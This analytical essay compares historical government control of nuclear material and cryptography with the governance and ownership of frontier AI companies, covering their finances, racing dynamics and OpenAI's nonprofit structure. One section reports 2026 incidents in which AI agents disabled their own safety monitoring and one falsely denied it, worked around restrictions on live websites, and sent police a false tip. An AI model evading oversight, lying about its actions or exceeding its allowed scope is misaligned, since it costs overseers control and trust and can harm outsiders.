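The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new US civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material in the country, including plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that could release large amounts of energy through a nuclear chain reaction. The Commission also owned every plant that could produce enough of this material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Nobody else could possess the material without permission. Transferring mined uranium ore also required a licence, except in unimportant quantities. The Commission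 could supply fissionable material to researchers and doctors, but never enough for a weapon.

This was a monopoly on ownership, but private companies still did much of the work. *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983) describes how the Commission kept the army's wartime practice of hiring corporations to run its plants and laboratories. Congress also exempted the Commission's own employees from civil service rules, giving the Commission unusual freedom to hire scientists.

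Congress opened the nuclear power industry to private companies in 1954, though the country had no urgent need for the electricity. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports that officials feared Britain or the Soviet Union would take the lead in civil nuclear power and gain prestige and allies. By then the United States also had enough uranium for its weapons. The new law let companies own reactors if they obtained a permit to build and a separate licence to load fuel and start operating. The government still owned the fuel, but offered to lend it free for seven years to companies that joined its demonstration programme.

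Electricity companies responded cautiously because nuclear plants would cost more than coal plants for years and a serious accident could ruin their owner. Congress addressed the accident risk in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which, as the legal reference article *Nuclear Power* explains, limited the industry's liability and assured the public of compensation. The industry therefore depended on the state for its fuel and for limits on its accident losses.

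In 1964 Congress allowed companies to own the fuel too. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) said that compulsory government ownership no longer suited a growing civilian industry. But the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) kept the Commission's power to regulate the material and its export.

A company could own a reactor full of fuel without being close to having a bomb, because most power reactors run on uranium with only a few per cent of the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, and a weapon normally needs around 90%. A bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and in the 1940s and 1950s only enormous plants could make them in quantity. The US Atomic Energy Commission spent three years and $3 billion expanding its plants after the Korean War began, and no private group could have built such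 a plant unnoticed. Power reactors do produce plutonium, which is one reason controls on the fuel continued after private companies owned it, but inspectors can count fuel rods and weigh what comes out of them.

Information was harder to control. The 1946 Act made data about nuclear weapons secret from the moment of its creation, even when a private scientist produced it without government funding. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts the case of *The Progressive*, a magazine that tried to publish an article, based on public sources, about how hydrogen bombs work. A court blocked the article in 1979 but lifted the order after a newspaper printed similar information. The information was now public, but readers still had no way to get the plutonium for a bomb.

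Even the control of materials worked only within American jurisdiction. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, three years after the Act, because a large state could build its own plants. The Commission also had the conflicting duties of promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. It granted a permit for an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie even though its own safety advisers had reservations. Walker and Wellock conclude that having both duties gradually damaged public confidence in the Commission's safety work.

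### How the cryptography boundary failed

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, so armies had to distribute and protect huge numbers of keys. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, proved that secure messages were theoretically possible without a shared secret if the recipient took part in the encryption. He tells the story in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*.

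His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, keeps them secret and announces their product, N. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power N, divides the result by N and sends the remainder. The recipient can use P and Q to recover the message, but an eavesdropper has to find the factors of N, which takes impractically long if the primes are large enough.

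For example, if the primes are 5 and 7, N is 35. To send the number 2, the sender divides 2³⁵ by 35 and sends the remainder, 18. The recipient uses the secret primes to work out two exponents, 3 and 5. Dividing 18³ by 5 leaves a remainder of 2, as does dividing 18⁵ by 7. The message must be 2, because it is the only number below 35 that leaves a remainder of 2 both when divided by 5 and when divided by 7.

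The method needs no rare material or special facilities, and a mathematician can explain it on a single page. GCHQ did not officially disclose its work until 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. But Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, about six years after GCHQ had it, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described a method nearly identical to Cocks's in 1977, less than four years after his.

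The US government first tried to control cryptography research. Diffie and Landau (2005) report in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that it wanted the same power over cryptography that it claimed over nuclear information. The National Security Agency (NSA) hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal restraints, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. An NSA employee warned a professional society that a talk by Hellman's group might break export law. The researchers consulted their university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway. In 1980 the NSA offered to take over all federal funding of unclassified cryptography research, which would have let it review every proposal for secrecy, but the White House decided that the National Science Foundation should keep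 funding such work too. Because the researchers worked for universities, the NSA couldn't simply order them to keep quiet.

Export controls were more effective. The State Department treated encryption as a munition, so companies needed a separate licence for each foreign customer. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to pay to maintain two versions of a product, so the controls also weakened the encryption that Americans could buy.

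Officials tried to separate civil from military encryption by its strength. Under a 1992 agreement, companies could easily export certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. According to Diffie and Landau, a personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key would have taken the same computer about 65,000 times as long, or over 5,000 years. But strength was a poor way to tell the two uses apart, because a bank that transfers a billion dollars needs encryption as strong as a general's, and both can run it on ordinary office computers.

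The controls also depended on stopping people from copying text. Philip Zimmermann wrote an email program, PGP, with much longer keys than the export rules allowed. While a grand jury was investigating, MIT Press published the program's code as a book, in type that computers could easily read. The government did not challenge the book, and the grand jury eventually dropped the case. Officials also promoted a stronger cipher, Clipper, for which federal agencies would hold spare keys. Nearly all the public comments opposed it, and few people used it.

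In November 1996 the US government began moving most encryption to the Commerce Department's less strict export list. Clinton (1996) set conditions for the move in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*. Officials could still refuse a licence when foreign companies sold a comparable product, and they were to control software based on what it did, regardless of its value as information. Both conditions soon came under pressure. Customers could buy from foreign competitors, and programmers abroad could add strong encryption to open-source programs after the programs had left the United States. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, won two court rulings that the controls violated his right to publish code, although the appeals court withdrew its ruling to allow a rehearing, which never took place.

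By 1999 a bill to relax the controls had passed five committees in Congress. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, and they needed that software to be secure. In January 2000 the government largely stopped using key length to decide what companies could export. The European Union removed most of its own controls that June, and the United States followed in July.

Diffie and Landau may have been inclined to judge the controls harshly, because Diffie had helped invent public-key cryptography and both worked for a computer company that stood to gain from looser rules. But the National Research Council's panel, many of whose members were former officials, also concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. Diffie and Landau themselves say that the controls achieved their purpose for forty of their fifty years, and a delay that long may have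 been valuable to an intelligence agency.

### Materials, copying, demand and employers

| | Nuclear energy | Public-key cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Enriched uranium and plutonium from a few huge plants | None beyond an ordinary computer |
| Ease of copying | Designs can spread, but every bomb needs more material | Anyone can copy a program at almost no cost |
| Civil demand | Weak at first, even with government help | Strong once business moved onto the internet |
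| Who employed the experts | Mostly government laboratories and their contractors | Universities and companies as well as intelligence agencies |

All four features favoured government control of nuclear technology and worked against it for cryptography, so comparing the two does not show which feature mattered most. The changes over time are more informative. Ciphers never required scarce materials, yet they remained almost entirely military for decades because few civilians needed them and the leading experts worked in secret. When universities began studying cryptography and businesses needed secure computers, the government lost control within about 25 years. Civil demand for nuclear power also grew, and private companies came to own both reactors and fuel, but the government kept control of the material. Control therefore seems to last longest when a technology depends on scarce materials,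 though two cases are limited evidence.

Aircraft fall somewhere in between. Diffie and Landau give the example of the Boeing 707, an airliner whose military versions carried cargo, refuelled other aircraft and gathered intelligence. Aircraft are harder to copy than software, but the civil market was too valuable to close. The United States allowed exports and considered each aircraft's equipment and buyer.

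Encryption policy had a similar outcome. The White House (1996) kept products designed specifically for military use on the munitions list when it moved other encryption products off the list. The 2000 rules freed most retail products, but still restricted many sales to foreign governments and set stricter terms for equipment that protects large communications networks. The government could no longer keep strong encryption from the public, but it could still control some specialised products and some sales to large customers.

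## Commercial developers and the case for leaving AI to them

Governments lost control of cryptography partly because businesses wanted it and could build it themselves. Frontier AI companies have a further advantage because each model helps pay for the next. A company sells access to a model and spends the revenue on computing power and staff to train a better one. Investors pay for much of the computing in advance because they expect this to continue. Universities and government laboratories sell little or nothing, so building a good model does not bring them a bigger budget.

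### The spending cycle

Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). It took in slightly more than that in the first quarter of 2026, then $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $16.96 billion in the third. Computing and infrastructure cost it $10 billion in the third quarter, about 59 cents of every dollar of revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Anthropic's model, Claude, also directly helps to build its successor. It wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

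Investors now supply more money than customers do. Anthropic raised over $107 billion from its November listing and the private share sale alongside it, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That is more than three times what customers had paid in the first nine months of the year. OpenAI, which is still private, told investors in October that its revenue was running at $50 billion a year, according to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

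The largest technology companies can also draw on profits from older businesses. Five of them plan to spend a total of up to $828 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Public research budgets are far smaller.

| Spender | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Amazon, capital spending | $220 billion |
| Alphabet, capital spending | Up to $205 billion |
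| Microsoft, capital spending | About $170 billion |
| Meta, capital spending | Up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX, capital spending | Up to $88 billion |
| US federal research and development, all fields | Roughly $200 billion |
| US National Science Foundation | Roughly $9 billion |

Amazon alone plans to spend about as much as the US government spends on all research and development, including weapons. This overstates the gap in research spending, because many of the new data centres will serve customers and some of Amazon's money will go to warehouses. But a university that wants to train a frontier model needs the same chips, and the National Science Foundation's whole budget would cover about four days of the five companies' spending.

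A government could afford to compete. The United States spends about $1 trillion a year on defence, so Congress could match the spending of any one of these companies. The argument that only companies have enough capital is therefore strong against universities and charities, but for governments it depends on what voters and legislators would accept.

The cycle could also stall. Four of the five companies, all but Microsoft, spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) points out that Anthropic needs yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup the cost of the computing it has agreed to buy. It may get there, but growth slowed from 146% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Some of the demand is also circular. The Decoder's *Big Tech commits at least $610 billion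 to AI* (2026) explains that large companies invest in AI developers, which spend the money on those companies' cloud services, and the resulting revenue helps justify more data centres.

Relying on investors lets these companies raise so much capital, but it also makes cutting back hard, because investors would take it as a loss of confidence and sell. Gil Luria, an analyst at the financial firm DA Davidson, said in *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high* (Day and Bang, 2026) that the big companies see a market in which the winner takes most or all of the business, and that none of them is willing to lose.

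### Speed, competition and dispersed power

Adam Thierer, an analyst who favours free markets, makes a broad case for private development in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that nobody knows in advance which technical approach or product will work, and that markets reveal this because many companies try and most of them fail. In his view, if the government owned or co-owned AI companies, officials would have to choose which ones to support and which methods to develop. They would also gain influence over speech, since people increasingly get information from AI models. Thierer would rather deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

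OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that more cuts were possible. This is some evidence for the benefits of competition, since a monopolist would have less reason to cut prices. However, Thierer's theory of discovery depends on who bears the losses from failure. If a new chatbot flops, its investors lose their money and everyone else learns something, but if a model helps a customer attack a hospital, the hospital bears the loss.

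Thierer also treats a minority government shareholding as a milder version of full state ownership. The comparison is loose, because a government can hold shares in a company without choosing its technical methods.

Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, argues that because government bureaucracies try to be cautious and accountable, nationalised laboratories might build safer AI but would very likely build it more slowly and less well. He accepts that the case for state ownership is strongest for the few frontier models and weakest for the thousands of companies that build ordinary products on top of them. He also rejects comparing AI to uranium, because code and know-how have already spread to millions of laptops. That is true of open-weight models, but the weights of the most capable closed models remain in a few companies' data centres, where a state could still take control of them.

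Faster development brings cheaper medicines and software sooner, but it gives safety researchers less of the time they need to study models at each level of capability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this objection and adds that fierce competition draws both people and AI labour away from safety work. Anyone who accepts Khanna's trade of safety for speed has to believe that the loss to safety research is small.

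### Bostrom's open global investment model

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the 1990s, has proposed a way private development might be improved. His paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. He describes the present system as a rough approximation of his model, and offers the model for comparison with other plans, without strong conviction that it is the best.

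In this design, an AGI company lists its shares on a stock exchange and sells them worldwide. Foreign governments and citizens, including those of rival countries, may buy them, perhaps up to 20% of the total for each country. Ideally, charities and other nonprofits would also own a substantial stake. The company can issue shares with one, ten or a thousand votes each and reserve those with more votes for its founders or for citizens of countries that accept common rules on responsible AI. Its board meets more often than most and has its own resources for checking on managers.

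The host government, which Bostrom assumes is American, keeps its ordinary powers. It can ban a product, halt the development of more advanced models until they meet safety standards, and vet employees to prevent spying. But it promises not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

Investors may doubt that such a promise would hold once the company is worth trillions, so Bostrom suggests ways to deter a breach. The company could keep some data centres and weights abroad. Each country in a group could also hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages to the American data centres, which would shut down if too few arrived. Two-thirds of the group could stop the centres this way, but no single country could.

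Wide ownership is supposed to protect the company and calm its rivals. A Chinese official or a Gulf investment fund with a large stake would have less reason to sabotage the company or to race against it at any cost, and wealthy Americans with shares would oppose a seizure. Bostrom also wants to rely on property law because it already exists and has lasted. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, even from foreigners. Agreements between governments are weaker, since Congress can override even a treaty by passing a later law. Britain helped the United States build the atomic bomb, and Roosevelt promised Churchill that they would continue to cooperate after the war, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the cooperation.

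Property law protects some investors much better than others. Bostrom acknowledges that the US government has frozen or seized foreign assets during security crises. Investors in rival states therefore have the least secure rights, even though including them would do the most to prevent a race. It also seems very unlikely that an American president would let foreign governments control access to data centres that the military depends on.

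The model can have one leading company or several. If there is one, the government helps it, hinders its competitors and lets it buy them. Bostrom takes no side, but the choice affects another advantage he claims. In replies to comments on the paper, he says his model offers two vetoes, because a dangerous system needs the approval of both the company and the government, while in a government project it needs only the government's. If there are several companies, one company's veto stops only its own system, and a competitor may go ahead. A single company's veto means more, but then there is no competition, and competition is much of Thierer's reason for preferring private development.

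### Shares, votes and inequality

Bostrom argues that his model would spread the gains more equally around the world than a project owned by the American public. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. He estimates about 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and calculates 0.96 for a project in which every American has an equal stake and nobody else has any.

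Both figures fit the same formula for the world's Gini coefficient, 1 − p(1 − g), where p is the fraction of the world's people who own something and g is the Gini coefficient among those owners. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, and in Bostrom's example they all own equal amounts, so p = 0.042, g = 0, and the world's coefficient is 0.958.

The figure for shares is much less certain. Bostrom starts from the coefficient for all wealth, 0.889, and raises it a little because share ownership is more concentrated. But many people with some wealth, such as a house or a field, own no shares. If a fifth of the world's people own shares, counting those who hold them through pensions, a world figure of 0.92 would require a coefficient of 0.6 among the owners. A coefficient of 0.8 among the owners would give a world figure of 0.96, the same as for the American project. Bostrom notes that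 the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the country's publicly traded shares, which makes 0.8 at least as plausible as 0.6.

The result also depends on the measure used. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, owned an American project equally, the best-off 1% of the world's people would own about 24% of it. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably a larger fraction of its shares. By this measure the American project is clearly more equal than ownership by shareholders, although 95.8% of people get nothing from it.

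The two figures also rest on different assumptions. The one for the American project assumes perfectly equal stakes, which Bostrom calls optimistic, and so makes the project look better than it probably would be in practice. The one for shares reflects how unequal wealth is now. Bostrom is right that taxes would spread some of a company's profits to people who own no shares, including people abroad when foreign shareholders pay tax in their own countries. His model seems likely to spread the gains across more countries, but he has not shown that it would spread them more equally among people.

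Owning shares is also a poor substitute for political influence. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its public offering for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). But the company has five classes of stock and sold only one of them to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the founders' 50.1% of the votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

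If the other 49.9% of Anthropic's votes were distributed the way Bostrom thinks share ownership is worldwide, the Gini coefficient for votes would be about 0.501 + 0.499 × 0.91, or 0.955, almost exactly his figure for the American project. This figure understates the inequality in power, because 50.1% of the votes is enough to win every decision made by majority rule.

Ordinary listed companies, with one vote per share, come closer to Bostrom's ideal. Three asset managers still control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies. Bostrom compares them to elected representatives, but in an election people with no savings get the same vote as everyone else. Compared with a government project under democratic control, his model would move influence from Americans without savings to foreigners who have them. That may be fair to the foreigners, but it would do little for most people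 in poor countries, who would have almost no say in either case. Bostrom admits this and suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them.

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum that republished Bostrom's paper, raised the further objection that protecting existing owners would secure a vast fortune for founders and early investors who, in the commenter's view, made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that people who invested under the existing rules deserve some protection from later confiscation, and that governments could still tax very large gains more heavily. It is hard for him to say how heavily, because his model is meant partly to remove the threat of such taxes.

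### Harm to people who are not customers

Companies have good reasons to look after customers, who can leave, but weaker reasons to protect anyone else. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable. Australians whose records were in the system had no contract with OpenAI and could not take their business elsewhere.

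One answer is to make developers pay for the harm they cause. But the largest possible damages exceed what any company could pay, so a developer would ignore part of the risk even if courts always reached the right verdict. Courts may also be unable to decide whether a developer or its customer was to blame.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers volunteer for oversight by private bodies that the government authorises. If a body certified that a developer met a high standard of care, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models could no longer sue the developer for damages. Ball wants several such bodies to compete, because he thinks a single regulator would adapt too slowly. He also wants them to judge the whole company rather than each model, since developers change their models almost weekly.

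Ball's plan could produce better precautions than lawsuits do, especially against harms too large for any company to pay for. But developers choose and presumably pay their certifier, so they have a reason to prefer a lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against this, but their effect depends largely on whether the government would really withdraw a certifier's licence. Under the plan, the hospital in the earlier example could sue only the attacker, who probably has no money.

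### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) modelled how competition could lead developers to neglect safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits it as the first formal account of such a race to the bottom.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters. When it is small, the teams are so evenly matched that a small cut in safety can decide the winner.

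Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the team gains seε/μ. But its AI also becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, a loss of ε/n. No team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that number is above 1.

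If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins and takes only as much risk as it needs to stay ahead of the second. Its safety level is the capability gap between the two teams divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1.

The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 2.

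| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = ½ | 5 teams, e = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams nearly always mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 4 and e = ½, for example, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

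In the model, information usually increases the danger as well. The risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, though public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. AI developers publish test results and outsiders rank their models, so the real situation is closer to public knowledge than to ignorance. But the table suggests that hiding capabilities from rivals would help little in a field of five, because the risk is about the same whether teams know everyone's capability or only their own.

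The model doesn't include profit, so its teams could just as well be government laboratories. It therefore supports having fewer developers with less enmity between them, whoever owns them. If two government projects with an enmity of 1 replaced five companies with an enmity of ½, the risk with public information would fall only from 45% to 42%. A national project might even increase the risk if its main effect was to persuade another country that it had to win.

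The model leaves out regulators, customers who avoid unsafe products, and any prize for coming second. Each team also chooses its level of safety only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead lets two companies adjust their speed continuously. In one equilibrium, companies that are tied both pause unless their models are too far ahead of what safety research can handle, in which case they race. In another equilibrium they always race, and faster safety research does not remove it. Which of the two happens depends partly on what each company expects the other to do.

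An experiment gives some support to the worry about rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race responded to their opponent's previous choices and chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. Players risk much less than a company or its neighbours do, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

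Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Two months later his company sold shares to investors who expect very fast growth. He may well be sincere, but a company that slowed down alone would find it harder to pay for the computing power it has already promised to buy.

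### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI gave the clearest example of restraint. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

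A company under heavy competition can therefore give up a release. OpenAI gave up fairly little, however, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers also dislike a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so the safe decision was largely the profitable one too. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the public comes closer to that test, although the company still gave selected customers access.

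By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On 20 October it described two more recent cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one falsely denied doing so.

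Anthropic published a similar account that month, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal tests. One model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police marked the tip as spam and later said it was unacceptable that Anthropic took two months to find and report the mistake.

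These incidents show weaknesses in how the companies supervise their agents, but they are poor evidence that profit is the cause, because no government laboratory or independent charity trains comparable models. A state laboratory that trained agents by the same methods would probably see much of the same behaviour. Commercial pressure might explain why the companies tested agents on the live internet before they could supervise them properly, but so might carelessness or rivalry between states. Counting published cases would also make the companies that disclose the most look worse.

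Some employees concluded that the companies were not careful enough. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

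Insiders see things outsiders can't, and they give up a lot of money when they leave, so their warnings deserve some weight. But two resignations are a small sample from companies with thousands of employees. They also don't show what an ordinary profit-seeking company would do, because Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation whose trust elects most of the board, and a nonprofit controls OpenAI. If the critics are right, either these arrangements are too weak to resist commercial pressure, or the problem comes from rivalry or founders' confidence in their own judgement.

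On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of today's AI methods who now leads a nonprofit laboratory, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). One objection is that if the people most willing to delay a release all leave, others will make the decision. But respected safety researchers who stay help a company recruit and raise money. One commenter on Bostrom's paper argued that the early support of such people accounts for a large part of Anthropic's value. Whether they do more good by staying depends on how often they can stop a release, and outsiders cannot tell how much staff pressure influenced the decisions on Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra.

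## OpenAI and control by a nonprofit

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 to keep commercial pressure out of AI research. It now sells AI to hundreds of millions of people, but it still has a nonprofit board whose members cannot take home the surplus, a restriction that is Hansmann's remedy for contract failure. Since 2019, however, OpenAI has depended on money, computers and staff that the board does not control.

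### A charity that needed billions

In 2016 OpenAI asked the US tax authorities to recognise it as a charity. TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI's growth raises questions about charitable compliance* describes the application, in which OpenAI said it wanted to develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It planned no commercial products or joint ventures with companies, and it promised to make its research freely available. Its planned projects included a household robot and a program that could master many games.

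OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion, but donations came to only about $130 million. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported that Elon Musk gave $38 million of that. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reported that OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, a rate at which Musk's $38 million would cover about seven and a half hours.

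Donors get no financial return, so few people will give billions to a laboratory that may fail. Unlike Google, a charity also cannot offer researchers shares. In early 2018 Musk himself proposed either taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or merging OpenAI into Tesla. The other founders refused, and he left the board that year. By then the founders seem to have disagreed more about who would be in charge than about whether to take commercial money.

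In 2019 OpenAI created a company under the nonprofit's control and moved most of its work there. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, which for the first investors was 100 times their investment. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. The nonprofit's own spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

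A cap of a hundred times their money does little to restrain investors, who have the same reasons to want growth as ordinary shareholders until they reach it. The nonprofit had much less to gain from ordinary success. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI staff, lawyers and advocacy groups, notes that the nonprofit's direct stake was reportedly about 2% by November 2023. The board could therefore put safety before revenue at little financial loss to the nonprofit, but almost everyone the board depended on would lose money if it did.

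### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and said he had not been consistently candid with them. They had a clear legal right to do this, and investors had no vote.

Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became its chair.

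The board could have kept the weights, but without staff or Microsoft's computers it could not have trained another model or served customers for long. Its right to dismiss the chief executive gave it little power once using that right meant losing the company. Employees had the most power in practice because they could leave together for jobs elsewhere.

The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They gave the staff almost no explanation, and might have kept more of their support by making the case in advance. A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI found that the directors had acted within their discretion, and that they dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because they feared a particular product. So while the episode is strong evidence about who held power at OpenAI, it is weak evidence about what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous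 model. Some employees might support the board in that case, though their shares would still give them a financial reason to oppose it.

### Funding that depended on conversion

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert into a more ordinary for-profit company within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese group that led a round of up to $40 billion in 2025, could cut that round to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The nonprofit's directors could refuse to restructure, but the company would then have lost money it was already planning to spend.

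In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public-benefit corporation (PBC) run the whole business, while the nonprofit hired its own staff and pursued charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder without control. Its stake would reportedly have been worth about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain estimates at 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation.

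A group of charities led by the San Francisco Foundation petitioned California's attorney general in April 2025. They argued that OpenAI had failed to protect its charitable assets, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the charities had serious misconceptions about its charitable focus and plans.

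Investors had pushed the nonprofit towards giving up control, but by the time OpenAI replied, it had already dropped that part of the plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this to pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Delaware had opened its review in October 2024, within days of the funding round, and hired its own financial adviser.

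### The settlement of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The restructuring removed the caps on returns. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, as Fortune (2025) reported.

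The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, not through its 26% stake. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of the terms, and Not For Private Gain found others in the company's charter.

| Decision | Who makes it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the company's directors | The foundation's board | Seven of its eight members initially sat on both boards |
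| Removing them | The foundation's board, or two-thirds of shareholders' votes | Other shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in twelve months |
| Halting the release of a model | The foundation's safety committee | A document that defines some of its powers is not public |
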